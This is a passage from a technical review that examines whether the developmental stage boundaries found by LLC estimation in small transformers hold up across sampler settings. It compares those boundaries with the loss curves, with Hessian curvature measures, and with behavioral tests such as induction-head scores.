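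λ̂(τ) = ((τ − 1)/τ) · λ̂(τ − 1) + (nβ/τ) · [ℓ(w_τ) − ℓ(w∗)]

which is simply nβ times the average excess loss so far. They average it over the chains and draw it on top of the traces of the individual chains.

The sampler diverges when the gradient term is so large that each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands higher on the other side. The displacement grows without limit if a is below −1, which happens when bh + g exceeds 2. With b = 0.01, this requires a curvature above about 200. The trace rises sharply, often until the numbers overflow.

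The estimate goes wrong well before that point. When bh + g is 1, at a curvature of about 100, the chain is stable but its variance is twice what it should be, so the direction contributes about 1 to the estimate instead of about 1/2. The error isn't visible in the trace, which levels off as a good trace would.

Hoogland and colleagues warn that a sampler whose settings behave well at the end of training can diverge earlier, when the geometry is more complex. Their curvature measurements for this model, the trace and largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, rise until about step 20,000 and then fall for the next 100,000 steps. If the revision's label is right, the grid sits near the steepest part of that stretch, a sensible place to look for instability. Overshooting would inflate the estimate most around step 20,000, where these measurements peak, and could shift the estimate's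 peak at step 40,000 earlier.

If the step size is too small, the chain has not converged by the last step, so the trace is still climbing and the estimate is too low. The shortfall is largest in shallow directions, where the pull back toward the checkpoint is weakest and the variance takes longest to settle. A short chain therefore has much the same effect as a high cutoff on curvature.

The running average also lags behind the current loss. If the excess loss climbs steadily from zero, its average is only half its current value. Late in a long chain, the average can look nearly flat while the loss is still changing, so it helps to plot the loss at each step as well.

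If the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak, a chain can escape to parameters with lower loss than the checkpoint's. Its trace then bends downward and may cross zero. A true learning coefficient can't be negative, so a negative estimate is a clear sign that something went wrong.

A partial escape is harder to see. Suppose a chain's loss stays a fixed amount above the checkpoint's for 4,000 steps, then drops to the same amount below it for the last 1,000. The running estimate ends at 60% of its earlier level, which is still positive. Averaging over ten chains hides the drop further if only one or two of them escape, so the plot should include the individual traces.

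The stage table shows that the loss falls by 2.21 during LR2. With nβ at 66.7, a chain that started at step 1,000 and reached the loss of step 40,000 would lower the estimate by up to 147, about as much as the whole measured rise in that stage. A chain that found an improvement of only 0.3 would lower it by 20. In LR4 the loss falls by just 0.05, so the same kind of escape would lower the estimate by about 3. If chains drifted slightly toward lower loss throughout training, the error would be largest early in LR2 and would exaggerate the rise that follows. Hoogland and colleagues found stable estimates throughout training once the pull was strong enough, which is evidence against large escapes but doesn't rule out a small, steady drift.

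They also use traces to check the loss itself. Strictly, the theory applies to a loss that is a negative log-likelihood, but the training loss adds up predictions from overlapping parts of the same sequence. They compared estimates from the two kinds of loss and got the same order of checkpoints, which turning points depend on. The values were also nearly the same, except at the final checkpoint, where the training loss gave a higher one. This comparison doesn't involve the sampler's settings, though, so it can't replace the missing comparison of those settings.

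### How many draws, and how far they reach

For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps at each checkpoint and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each as burn-in, which leaves 40,000 draws. For the two-layer language model, they ran 20 chains of 200 steps, or 4,000 draws. In the first version of the paper, they mention a burn-in only for the regression model.

These numbers make the language model's estimates look much rougher than they probably are. Consecutive draws are correlated, so the precision of the estimates depends on how quickly that correlation fades. In the flattest directions, only the pull brings the chain back, and it takes about 1/g steps to get one independent reading of the squared displacement.

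The language model's sampler used a step size of 0.001 and a γ of 100, so g is 0.05 and an independent reading takes about 20 steps. That gives ten independent readings per chain and 200 in all. For the regression model, the total is 40 if the pull was 0.001 and 400 if it was 0.01. In both models, readings become independent in fewer steps along steeper directions.

The missing burn-in would also have a small effect in a quadratic landscape. Averaging over all 200 steps would lower the contribution of the flattest directions by about 5%, or 10% if the experiments used half the standard pull, and would lower that of steeper directions by less. A real landscape can have slower directions than this calculation allows for, because of minibatch noise and curved valleys.

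More chains would reduce the random error, but slowly. If the chains are independent, a standard deviation of 4.2 for an average of ten implies about 13 for a single chain, which fits the wide error bars that Hoogland and colleagues show across chains. Halving the standard deviation of the average would take 40 chains, and estimating one full curve already took up to 72 CPU-hours.

The same quantities determine how far the sampler can move. In a flat direction, where only the noise and the pull act, the variance v follows

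v(s + 1) = (1 − εγ/2)² · v(s) + ε

and starting from zero, the solution is approximately

v(s) ≈ (1 − exp(−εγs)) / γ

The typical displacement after T steps is therefore about √(εT) if the pull is negligible, and it never gets much above 1/√γ.

For the regression model, √(εT) = √(0.0003 × 5,000) ≈ 1.2. The cap is lower, at 0.39 for the weaker pull and 0.12 for the stronger one. For the language model, √(εT) is 0.45 and the cap is 0.10 (0.14 with half the pull). So in both transformers, unlike in the ResNet18 runs of Lau and colleagues, the localization strength determines how far the sampler moves, and running longer chains would barely change that distance.

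These are distances per parameter. If all 51,717 of the regression model's parameters were flat, the total distance would be about 227 times as large. A move of 0.1 hardly changes a weight of 1, but it can turn a weight of 0.01 into one about ten times larger, of either sign. At that distance, the sampler may be measuring features of the landscape that the curvature at the checkpoint doesn't predict.

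### How a rise can become a fall

Suppose, though, that the landscape really is quadratic as far as the sampler can reach, and that the sampler works perfectly. The settings can still reverse the direction of the curve. Adding up the contributions of all the directions gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ)

where μᵢ is the curvature in direction i. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* gives this formula with the localization written as a radius, and points out that it is half of a count that David MacKay introduced in 1992 for the number of parameters that the data determine well.

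In a hypothetical example with nβ = 20, checkpoint A has 100 directions of curvature 1, and checkpoint B, later in training, has 60 directions of curvature 10. All other directions are flat. The true learning coefficient falls from 50 at A to 30 at B.

| Localization strength γ | Estimate at A | Estimate at B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3 | 20.0 | rise |
| 16 | 27.8 | 27.8 | none |
| 1 | 47.6 | 29.9 | fall |

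At γ = 100 the sampler mostly misses the shallow directions, so the 60 steep ones at B count for more than the 100 shallow ones at A. At γ = 1 it detects nearly all of both. The curve would therefore rise between the checkpoints with one setting and fall with the other, even though neither run has noise, bias or a visible fault, and the traces would level off in both.

Only the ratio of γ to nβ matters here, and the reversal happens at a ratio of 0.8. Raising nβ above 125 while keeping γ at 100 would have the same effect as lowering γ below 16.

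The two possible cutoffs for the published regression curve, 0.1 and 1, lie on opposite sides of that value. From A to B, the estimate would fall from 45.5 to 29.7 at a cutoff of 0.1, but rise slightly from 25.0 to 27.3 at a cutoff of 1. The curvatures in this example are made up, so it doesn't show that the real curve would reverse, but the uncertainty about one decimal place in the paper is large enough that it could matter.

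A gradual version of the example shows how γ can move or remove a stage boundary. Let x run from 0 at checkpoint A to 1 at checkpoint B. The network gains steep directions at a constant rate, so it has 60x of them, and loses shallow ones at an increasing rate, so it has 100(1 − x²) left. The true coefficient peaks at x = 0.30. The estimated curve peaks at 0.31 with γ = 1 and at 0.50 with γ = 16. With γ = 100 it rises all the way to B, so the boundary rule would find no turning point between the checkpoints.

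If a network's curvatures fall into two groups, one far above the cutoff and one far below, small changes in γ or nβ won't change the count. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory* found no such gap in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Over a wide range of settings, the quadratic part of the paper's estimates grew roughly as the 0.6 power of nβ/γ, or about fourfold for every tenfold increase in the ratio. One transformer of a different size and kind can't settle whether the regression model has a gap, but the result makes one seem less likely.

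This matters for the peak at the end of LR2, which looks very safe if noise and the tolerance are the only concerns. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that part of the fall after the peak comes from weights that shrink to zero, so that many other parameters stop affecting the output. If those parameters were already in shallow directions, a sampler with a high cutoff would barely have counted them, so it would record a smaller fall. If they were in steep directions, the fall would show up at almost any setting. A full curve at a second value of γ would help tell these cases apart.

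### Nobody has reported rerunning the boundary rule

Neither version of the paper reports such a curve. Hoogland and colleagues used the grid to pick one combination of settings, estimated the whole curve with it, and applied the boundary rule to the result. They don't report applying the rule to curves from other points on the grid. Their list of choices the stages are sensitive to includes no sampler settings.

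The dataset-size and seed checks do produce full curves, and the paper describes their overall shape as stable. But it does not list the boundaries for each curve, so a shifted or missing boundary could have gone unnoticed.

The paper's code is public in the repository timaeus-research/icl. The repository's front page, Timaeus' *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Leanring* [sic], explains how to regenerate the figures, train the models and run the estimator. It points to folders of settings for calibration and for estimating the coefficient over training, and mentions figures for experiments and seeds that the paper leaves out. It has no mention of rerunning the boundary rule across sampler settings, though somebody may have tried this without writing it up.

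The experiment would require little compute by current standards. The regression model has 190 checkpoints, and at 72 CPU-hours per curve, eight combinations of γ and nβ would take at most 576 CPU-hours, or about six hours on 96 processors. Using chains as short as those in the dataset-size check would cut that by two thirds. The combinations would have to include both readings of the published pull. A useful report would give the boundary steps for each curve and the traces that show which chains had converged.

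## Whether the loss curve already shows the boundaries

Without a second LLC curve, the loss is the obvious check on the boundaries. Computing it takes one pass over a test set and no sampler, so a bend in the loss at the same step would support a boundary whatever the values of γ and nβ. But it would also make the LLC less useful, because anyone could have found that boundary from the loss with less compute.

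Hoogland and colleagues say that two of the regression model's boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000, are "clearly visible in the loss", unlike the language model's. They don't say this about the regression model's other two boundaries, at steps 126,000 and 320,000.

### Three curves with the same smoothing

The statement accompanies two figures, one for each network. Each figure shows the test loss, the LLC estimate and the weight norm (the overall size of the parameters). Hoogland and colleagues smoothed all three curves in the same way and plotted their slopes underneath, calculated both from the smoothed curves and from the raw differences between checkpoints. But they list boundaries only for the LLC, so "clearly visible" is a judgment by eye.

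Dividing each stage's loss drop by its length in log t gives a rough rate of improvement. In the regression model, the loss falls by an average of 0.60 per unit of log t in LR2 but only 0.061 in LR3, a tenfold slowdown that is easy to see in the loss curve. The rate then hardly changes, at 0.054 in LR4 and 0.065 in LR5. The average slope of the LLC estimate changes much more, from −11 in LR3 to −47 in LR4 and +8 in LR5, so the last two boundaries are large features of the LLC curve but almost absent from the loss curve.

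The language model's loss falls by 0.62 per unit of log t in LM2, 0.67 in LM3 and 0.58 in LM4, which is close to a straight line from step 900 to step 17,000. In LM5 the rate drops to 0.32. So there is a slowdown somewhere around the last boundary, but an average can't tell us whether it is a sharp bend or a gradual one. (LM1 and LR1 start at step 0, where log t is undefined, so this check can't cover the first boundary in either network.)

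Averages also hide short features, and the language model's loss curve has at least one. Hoogland and colleagues mention that the LLC dip in LM3 comes before a noticeable bump in the loss, as does the dip in the one-layer model. The loss curve alone would therefore have shown that something happened in this part of training, but not the steps where the dip begins and ends.

### Splitting the estimate in two

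The loss and the LLC estimate are not independent measurements, because the loss is part of the estimate. Write S for the mean loss along the sampler's chains and ℓ for the checkpoint's own loss. The estimate is nβ(S − ℓ), so its change over a stage is

Δλ̂ = nβ (ΔS − Δℓ)

If the sampled loss S is the same at both ends of a stage, the LLC changes by −nβΔℓ. If S stays constant throughout, the LLC curve is the loss curve turned upside down and stretched by a factor of 21.7 for the language model or 66.7 for the regression model.

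*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows how much the choice of subtracted loss matters in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Cai computed two curves from the same chains. The first, the usual estimate, subtracts each checkpoint's own loss from the sampled loss, and the second subtracts a fixed loss taken from the end of training. Between epochs 40 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the first curve rose from 253 to 373 and the second fell from 503 to 91. The first curve rose because the checkpoint's loss fell faster than the sampled loss did.

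Hoogland and colleagues don't report this split for their transformers, but it can be calculated from their published figures. The second column below shows how much the estimate would have changed if only the checkpoint's loss had changed. The last column shows the change in sampled loss needed to explain the difference.

| Stage | Change expected from the loss alone | Reported change in LLC estimate | Implied change in sampled loss |
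|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | +50.6 | +26.4 | −1.11 |
| LM2 | +26.5 | +22.5 | −0.18 |
| LM3 | +3.9 | −1.57 | −0.25 |
| LM4 | +8.7 | +8.62 | 0.00 |
| LM5 | +7.4 | +1.77 | −0.26 |
| LR1 | +21.3 | +21.4 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | +147 | +149 | +0.02 |
| LR3 | +4.7 | −12.3 | −0.25 |
| LR4 | +3.3 | −44.1 | −0.71 |
| LR5 | +1.9 | +3.56 | +0.02 |

These figures are calculated from rounded numbers, and rounding alone means the 21.3 for LR1 could be anything from 21.0 to 21.7. The published losses also come from a test set of 512 text sequences or 2,048 regression sequences, while the estimator uses the sampler's own batches. If a change in loss differed by 0.01 between the two, the second column would be off by 0.2 for the language model and 0.7 for the regression model.

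Sampler noise is a bigger worry for the small stages. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 4.2, so the gap of 1.6 in LR5 is within the noise, and the near-perfect match in LR1 is partly luck. But none of these problems could change the LR4 value from +3.3 to −44.1.

The table also helps determine whether the regression model's final multiplication used an nβ of 66.7 or 148, which the model's settings leave unclear. Dividing the reported rise by the loss drop gives 66.9 for LR1 and 67.4 for LR2. If the multiplier was 148, the sampled loss must have fallen by about 55% as much as the checkpoint's loss in both stages, coincidentally giving ratios close to 66.7. It is much more likely that the multiplier was 66.7 and the sampled loss barely changed.

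### Where the LLC curve is the loss upside down

In LR1, LR2 and LM4, the net change in the LLC estimate gives almost no information beyond the loss drop. The same is nearly true of LM2, where the loss drop accounts for a rise of 26.5 and the reported rise is 22.5. The rise of 149 in LR2 is the largest change in either network, and we could have predicted it to within about 1% from the loss curve and the value of nβ.

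The sampled loss may stay so constant while the network learns regression because the sampler adds enough noise to wipe out whatever the network has learned. Over LR1 and LR2 together, the estimate rises by 170.4, equivalent to 2.55 in loss, while the checkpoint's loss falls by 2.53. So unless the estimate for the untrained network is negative, the parameters sampled at step 40,000 are on average about as bad as the untrained network, or worse. The estimate would then mostly measure how much performance the noise could destroy. Something similar may happen in larger models, since *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* found that estimates for the whole of Pythia-1B nearly mirror its loss.

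Singular learning theory allows a more favorable interpretation. Dividing the free energy, nℓ + λ log n, by n gives ℓ + λ(log n)/n. With β equal to 1/log n, this is the sampled loss, ℓ + λ/(nβ). When nβ is 66.7, n is about 400, so a constant sampled loss would mean that a Bayesian with about 400 data points has no preference between the regions. In the other stages, the sampled loss falls, or rises by only 0.02, which fits the idea that training moves toward lower free energy.

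This reading doesn't explain why the regression model should have the same free energy at steps 0, 1,000 and 40,000. A sampler that destroys all the structure in the weights explains this directly. The free energy formula also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, and an untrained network's weights aren't.

A second run with twice the nβ would help distinguish the two readings. If the sampled loss did not change, the estimate would double, whereas in the ideal case the estimate would stay the same.

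The curves can have different shapes within a stage even if their net changes match. The sampled loss could rise by 0.3 early in LR2 and fall back by the end. The totals in the table would be the same, but the LLC estimate would gain an extra 20 units and then lose them, which might be enough to create or remove a slowdown like those at the candidate boundaries of 7,500 and 23,000. Anyone with both published curves could recover the sampled loss by dividing the estimate by nβ and adding the loss. Applying the boundary rule to the sampled loss would show which boundaries come from the sampler and which from the loss.

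### Where the two curves part

In LM3, LR3 and LR4, the loss and the LLC estimate both fall. A fall in the checkpoint's own loss would by itself raise the estimate, so the sampled loss must have fallen further. In LR4 the sampled loss fell by 0.71, about 14 times as much as the checkpoint's loss, which fell by 0.05. The same kind of noise therefore raises the network's loss much less at step 320,000 than at step 126,000, and we could not have inferred this from the checkpoint's loss alone. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the weights that shrink to zero may be part of the reason.

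LM1 and LM5 are in between. The estimate rises in both, but by only about half of what the loss alone would give in LM1 and about a quarter in LM5.

These differences matter most for the turning-point boundaries. The loss falls over all ten stages, so an upside-down loss curve would rise throughout. Its rise could slow at a boundary, but the curve would not show the long falls in LR3 and LR4 or the dip in LM3. All four turning points therefore depend on the sampled loss.

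At a peak in the estimate, the sampled loss and the checkpoint's loss are falling at the same rate. When the checkpoint's loss falls at its average LR2 rate, the sampled loss would have to fall by 0.60 per unit of log t to keep the estimate from rising. At the LR3 rate, a tenth of that is enough. The bend in the loss curve therefore explains why the estimate peaks somewhere near step 40,000, but the exact step also depends on the sampled loss, which depends on γ and nβ. The loss curve thus supports a rough location for the LR2–LR3 boundary, but gives much weaker support for placing it at step 40,000.

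Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, provide further evidence that the sampled loss contains information beyond the checkpoint loss. They used the same kind of two-layer language model but let the sampler move only one attention head at a time. At any checkpoint, every head's estimate subtracts the same checkpoint loss, so if nβ is also the same, that loss cancels in the difference between two heads' estimates.

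The heads' curves started out similar and then separated. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves automatically by shape, the groups matched the head types they had identified from what the heads do. These differences can't reflect the loss, but the shape the curves share still could, and the boundaries LM1 to LM5 come from a curve for the whole model.

### Weight norm and curvature

The weight norm is a useful control because rescaling the weights can change the estimate without changing the true LLC. A transformer rescales its internal activations, so doubling certain groups of weights together leaves the output unchanged but cuts the curvature in those weight directions to a quarter. With nβ at 66.7 and γ at 6.7, a direction whose curvature drops from 1 to 0.25 contributes 0.36 to the estimate instead of 0.45.

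A peak in the LLC curve could come partly from growing weights. Hoogland and colleagues plot the weight norm and its slope next to the LLC for both networks, but they don't discuss whether the norm levels off at the boundaries or how much of the LLC curve it could explain.

Hoogland and colleagues also compare the LLC estimate with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures in different directions. For the regression model only, they estimated the largest eigenvalue and the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues, on a batch of 1,024 sequences. Both peak at about step 20,000, but the LLC estimate keeps rising for another 20,000 steps. The two Hessian measures turn upward again at about step 120,000, while the LLC estimate is still falling. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that three of the four boundaries do not show up in the Hessian.

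The one boundary the Hessian detects is presumably LR3–LR4, at step 126,000. This is a tolerance boundary with no visible counterpart in the loss, so the turn in curvature is some of the better evidence for it. The curvature also turns at step 20,000, close to the candidate boundary at 23,000 that appeared when Hoogland and colleagues loosened the tolerance. Saying that the Hessian "misses" boundaries assumes that the LLC boundaries are correct. Someone who started from the curvature could equally say that the five-stage list misses a transition at step 20,000.

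Hoogland and colleagues explain the disagreement by saying that the steepest directions dominate the Hessian's trace and top eigenvalue, whereas the LLC depends on finer details of degeneracy. This is plausible, but they don't test it, and those two numbers summarize the full Hessian poorly. If the loss is quadratic in the region the sampler explores, the LLC estimate is also a function of the Hessian: the soft count of curvatures above γ/nβ.

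In a purely quadratic landscape, the LLC estimate can rise while the Hessian's top eigenvalue and trace fall. In a made-up example with a cutoff γ/nβ of 0.1, an early checkpoint has 10 directions of curvature 50 and 100 directions of curvature 0.01. At a later checkpoint, those curvatures are 30 and 1. The top eigenvalue falls from 50 to 30 and the trace from 501 to 400, but the LLC estimate rises from 9.5 to 50.4 because the curvature of 100 directions now exceeds the cutoff. The same pattern appears between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and it can occur without any degeneracy that the Hessian misses.

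A fairer comparison would compute the soft count from all the eigenvalues at each checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the full Hessian grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large models. For 51,717 parameters, though, the matrix needs about 11 gigabytes in single precision, which is manageable. If the soft count had the same peaks and troughs as the LLC curve, the boundaries would come from ordinary curvature. Otherwise, something else must be affecting the sampler, such as higher-order terms, minibatch noise or a downhill slope at the checkpoint.

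### Looking for breaks in other loss curves

A proper test would be to run an automatic break detector on the loss curves of these two transformers and compare the breaks with the LLC boundaries. No published study seems to have done this for these models or similar ones.

The nearest is by Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, who trained language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. When they plotted the loss against the training step with both axes logarithmic, each curve looked like two straight lines joined by a bend. They fitted

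L(t) − a = b · t^(−c₀) · [1 + (t/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

where a is the loss that no amount of training removes, c₀ is the steepness before the bend, c₁ is the change in steepness, d is the step where the bend occurs and f sets how gradual it is. The bend came between steps 4,600 and 6,000 in all six models, and the fits were typically within 1% of the actual final loss.

This isn't directly comparable with the language model's boundary at step 6,500, because step numbers don't carry over between models with different batch sizes and learning rates. Mircea and colleagues' smallest model also has four times as many parameters as the language model. More importantly, they fitted a formula with exactly one bend, which can locate a slowdown but can't show whether a curve has one break or four. They also didn't estimate the LLC.

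*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) has a simpler rule that works for any training metric f. It picks the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

which is the change in slope between the window of Δ steps before t and the window after it. On a falling loss, this finds the sharpest slowdown. The rule also returns only one break, and the answer depends on Δ, much as the LLC boundaries depend on smoothing and tolerance. The same problem would affect any detector, so a fair comparison would have to vary the settings for both curves.

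Even a good detector would probably miss some real changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, warns that most transitions are too small to produce a bump in the total loss, and that a flat slope does not show that nothing happened. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found a transition in the word statistics of a small character-level transformer's output that was not apparent in the training or validation loss.

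The loss curve looks smooth mainly because it averages over many tokens. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) followed the loss on individual tokens in their contexts and found that each tends to drop over a limited stretch of training. These drops come at widely different times, so they add up to a smooth curve. Rising loss on some tokens can also cancel falling loss on others. Around the bend in their loss curves, Mircea and colleagues found that the average size of the changes in token losses fell by a factor of only 1.5, while increased cancellation between tokens cut the overall improvement tenfold.

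So the language model may well go through real transitions at steps 6,500 and 8,500 that barely show in its total loss. But this doesn't favor the LLC in particular, because the LLC estimate is also a single number computed from an average loss and can hide small changes in the same way.

Researchers can also break down the loss without a sampler. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits changes in the loss along different directions in parameter space and groups examples whose loss changed in similar ways. In both arithmetic and English text, some of these groups matched recognizable abilities. Like the LLC, this method doesn't require researchers to know in advance which ability to look for. Comparing the LLC curve with this method would be a harder test than comparing it with the total loss, particularly in LM3, where the LLC estimate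 moves by only 1.57.

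## Behavioral and structural checks of the stages

The loss curve shows few of the boundaries, so most of the outside support for the stages comes from tests of the two networks' behavior and structure. Hoogland and colleagues ran more than a dozen such tests at checkpoints throughout training. None of the tests uses SGLD, so a bad choice of γ or nβ can't affect their results.

A test supports a stage boundary only if what it measures starts changing, stops changing or changes direction near that boundary. The stages cover all of training, so every change falls within one of them, and a change that merely happens "during LM2" would also fit many other choices of boundaries.

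### Step 900 in the language models

Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data. This gives q(t′|t), the probability that t′ comes right after t. At 5,000 fixed positions in text, they compared q with the network's own prediction p for the next token:

B = −Σ q(t′|t) log p(t′)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the bigram score (a bigram is a pair of neighboring tokens), and its minimum is the entropy of q. It reaches this minimum only if the network's predictions exactly match those given by the pair counts. In the first version of the paper, Hoogland and colleagues report that the score is lowest at the LM1–LM2 boundary, where it is 0.3 nats (0.43 bits) above the entropy of q. It later rises, presumably because the network makes more use of the text before the current token.

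This is useful evidence because the bigram score has a minimum, which can be found without choosing a tolerance. The LLC curve only slows down at step 900, so the boundary there depends on the tolerance.

The next test concerns positional embeddings, the learned vectors that encode each token's position in the text. Hoogland and colleagues set all of them to zero during evaluation and measured the test loss at 13 positions, from the 1st to the 1,000th. Up to step 900, this made a negligible difference at every position. After that, the loss without the embeddings diverged from the normal loss.

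The embeddings begin to change earlier. At step 800, they are already spread about five times as widely along their main axis as in the untrained network. So if we dated the transition by the weights instead of the behavior, we would place it before the boundary.

To list common three- and four-token strings, Hoogland and colleagues split the 50,257 entries of GPT-2's vocabulary with their own smaller tokenizer and took the first 1,000 strings of each length. The n-gram score is the average loss at position n of ordinary text divided by the average loss on the last token of these strings. A score of 1 means the network does no better on the common strings than on other text. The scores for n = 3 and n = 4 rise to several times that level during LM2.

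These three results probably reflect a single event, although the tests date it well. To predict the third token of a common string, a network must use the order of the first two, so it needs positional information. Using more than one earlier token also moves its predictions away from the pair counts.

In the one-layer model, all three changes also occur at step 900, at the second plateau of its LLC curve, after the unexplained drop. Hoogland and colleagues report no change in behavior at the first plateau, near step 400, so these tests do not support that plateau.

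The two models had the same training data, vocabulary and batch size, which probably explains why their behavior changes at the same step, step 900. But the LLC estimate rises both before and after that step in the two-layer model, while in the one-layer model it falls until then. So the same change in behavior can occur with differently shaped LLC curves.

### The induction circuit and the later boundaries

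For the other three boundaries, the evidence comes from induction circuits, which let a transformer repeat a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. For example, the tokenizer splits the name "Dursley" into D, urs and ley. After the name has appeared once, the circuit makes "ley" a likely prediction after the next "urs". The circuit needs a previous-token head in the first layer, which records at each token which token came before it. It also needs an induction head in the second layer, which uses these records to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared.

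Hoogland and colleagues measured the heads on random token sequences, where ordinary language statistics are of no help:

- The **previous-token score** is the attention that the last token of a sequence gives to the token just before it, averaged over 10,000 sequences of 16 to 64 tokens. It rises over LM3 and LM4 in the two first-layer heads that end up in the circuit.
- The **prefix-matching score** uses 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens that contain the pattern A, B, …, A. It is the attention that the second A gives to the earlier occurrence, and it rises during LM4 in two second-layer heads.

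The appendices of both versions of the paper describe the prefix-matching score as attention to the first A, but the main text of the first version describes it as attention to B. An induction head should attend to B, the token it is going to copy, so the appendices are probably loosely worded.

The in-context learning score, a behavioral measure, is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over 100,000 rows of text. The score is more negative when the network predicts late tokens better than early ones. It drops during LM4, as the induction heads form.

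This sequence fits the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500, but Hoogland and colleagues date its steps only to the nearest stage. They also mention that previous-token attention rises in some heads during LM2, before the boundary. The first version of the paper places those heads in the second layer, while the revision places them in the first.

The composition score gives a much earlier start for the circuit. It measures how far a second-layer head reads from the directions that a first-layer head writes to:

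‖M W‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W‖)

Here the matrix W determines what the first-layer head writes, and the matrix M determines where the second-layer head attends. The two future induction heads begin to compose with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, more than 5,000 steps before LM3. Hoogland and colleagues take this to mean that the foundations of the circuit form before outputs or attention patterns measurably change.

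That is plausible, but it makes the boundaries harder to test. The circuit starts near step 900 judging by the weights, around step 6,500 by previous-token attention, and after step 8,500 by prefix matching. Each of these starts is close to a boundary, and we have no independent reason to prefer one over the others.

*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* (2024), a post that accompanied the first version, defines a boundary as a point where some structure or behavior has finished forming. The bigram minimum at step 900 fits this definition, but at steps 6,500 and 8,500 the attention scores are only beginning to rise. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* also states that the fall of the LLC estimate in LM3 "remains mysterious". The growth of previous-token heads shows that something happened in LM3, but we would expect new structure to raise the estimate.

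Hoogland and colleagues also highlighted the tokens in sample texts whose predictions changed most over a stage. Predictions improve for words such as "tell" and "about" in LM1, "Linux" and "Python" in LM2, and repeated names in LM3 and LM4. These examples make the stages easier to understand, but comparing two checkpoints can't show that the change began at one and ended at the other.

The tests showed no significant change in LM5, which takes up two thirds of the run. The loss falls by 0.34 in that stage, almost as much as in LM4, so the network was still learning something that the tests did not detect. In the three seeds where LM5 split into further stages, no known change in behavior corresponds to the extra boundaries.

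### The regression transformer

Without any examples, the best prediction in the regression task is zero, because the hidden weights average zero. The network's mean squared prediction falls during LR1 to a minimum of 0.1 slightly after step 1,000, compared with 4.125 for the true outputs (4 from the regression and 0.125 from the noise). At that point, the network predicts close to zero for everything. Like the bigram score, this measurement has a real minimum near a stage boundary, but the two match only within a tolerance.

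To check the interpretation, Hoogland and colleagues trained more networks on fixed sets of 16 to about a million tasks. The average task in such a set is not exactly zero. At their closest, the networks' predictions were nearer to those of the average task than to zero, as expected if the network learns the average first. These networks had a higher maximum learning rate and, by mistake, lacked a matrix after the attention layer.

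The regression model has two in-context learning scores. One compares the loss on the fourth example with the loss on the first, and the other compares the eighth with the fourth. Early in LR2, predictions on early examples improve while predictions on later ones temporarily get worse. The score for later examples levels off at about step 23,000, and the score for early examples improves until the end of training. So the network learns from context in LR2, but neither score marks the end of that stage at step 40,000.

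Tests on unusual inputs add more dates. Hoogland and colleagues multiplied the scale of the inputs by a factor g and followed the error over training. (Their formula makes g the variance of the inputs, but they divide the squared error by g², which only makes sense if g multiplies the inputs themselves.)

| Training steps | Change on unusual inputs |
|---|---|
| 1,000–4,000 | predictions shrink rapidly |
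| 4,000–23,000 | performance recovers for g below about 32 |
| 23,000–80,000 | predictions for larger g move closer to zero |
| 75,000–130,000 | they move away from zero again, and performance worsens for g above about 3 |
| from 320,000 | roughly constant |

The changes near 130,000 and 320,000 are close to boundaries in the five-stage list. Those near 23,000 and 80,000 instead match two of the four candidate boundaries that appeared when Hoogland and colleagues loosened the tolerance. The change at 4,000 matches no boundary in either list. In the first version, Hoogland and colleagues nevertheless describe the period from 1,000 to 4,000 as roughly the substage that ends at 7,500, which is a loose match.

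Behavioral evidence supports a stage boundary at step 23,000 better than one at step 40,000. At step 23,000, the score for later examples levels off and the trend on large inputs changes. The curvature of the loss peaks nearby, at about step 20,000. With the published tolerance, however, the LLC curve has no boundary at step 23,000.

**Layer-normalization weights.** A layer-normalization step rescales the network's internal activations and then multiplies each one by a learned weight. The step just before the output has 64 of these weights, and a large fraction of them go to zero during LR3 and LR4. In LR4, weights in earlier normalization layers also go to zero, especially in the one before the first attention block. Training used no weight decay or dropout that would push weights toward zero.

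The start of the collapse is uncertain. A figure caption in both versions places it toward the end of LR2, so before step 40,000. According to the text of the first version, the final weights stayed near their initial values until step 80,000, but the revision leaves out that sentence. Neither date closely matches the boundary.

The collapse could explain why the LLC estimate falls. If a normalization weight and its bias are both zero, the next layer receives nothing from that activation, and the weights that multiply it can take any value without changing the output. In the two attention blocks, 192 weights multiply each activation. If each of them had previously contributed the full 1/2 to the true LLC, setting one normalization weight and its bias to zero would lower it by 96.

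The estimate falls by only 56 over LR3 and LR4 together, so this argument can explain the direction of the fall but not its size. The weights may not have reached exactly zero, or the affected parameters may already have contributed little to the sampled estimate. Hoogland and colleagues offer the argument as intuition and say other causes may contribute.

**Attention entropy.** This score measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For a token with k positions to choose from, it is

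−Σ α log₂ α / log₂ k

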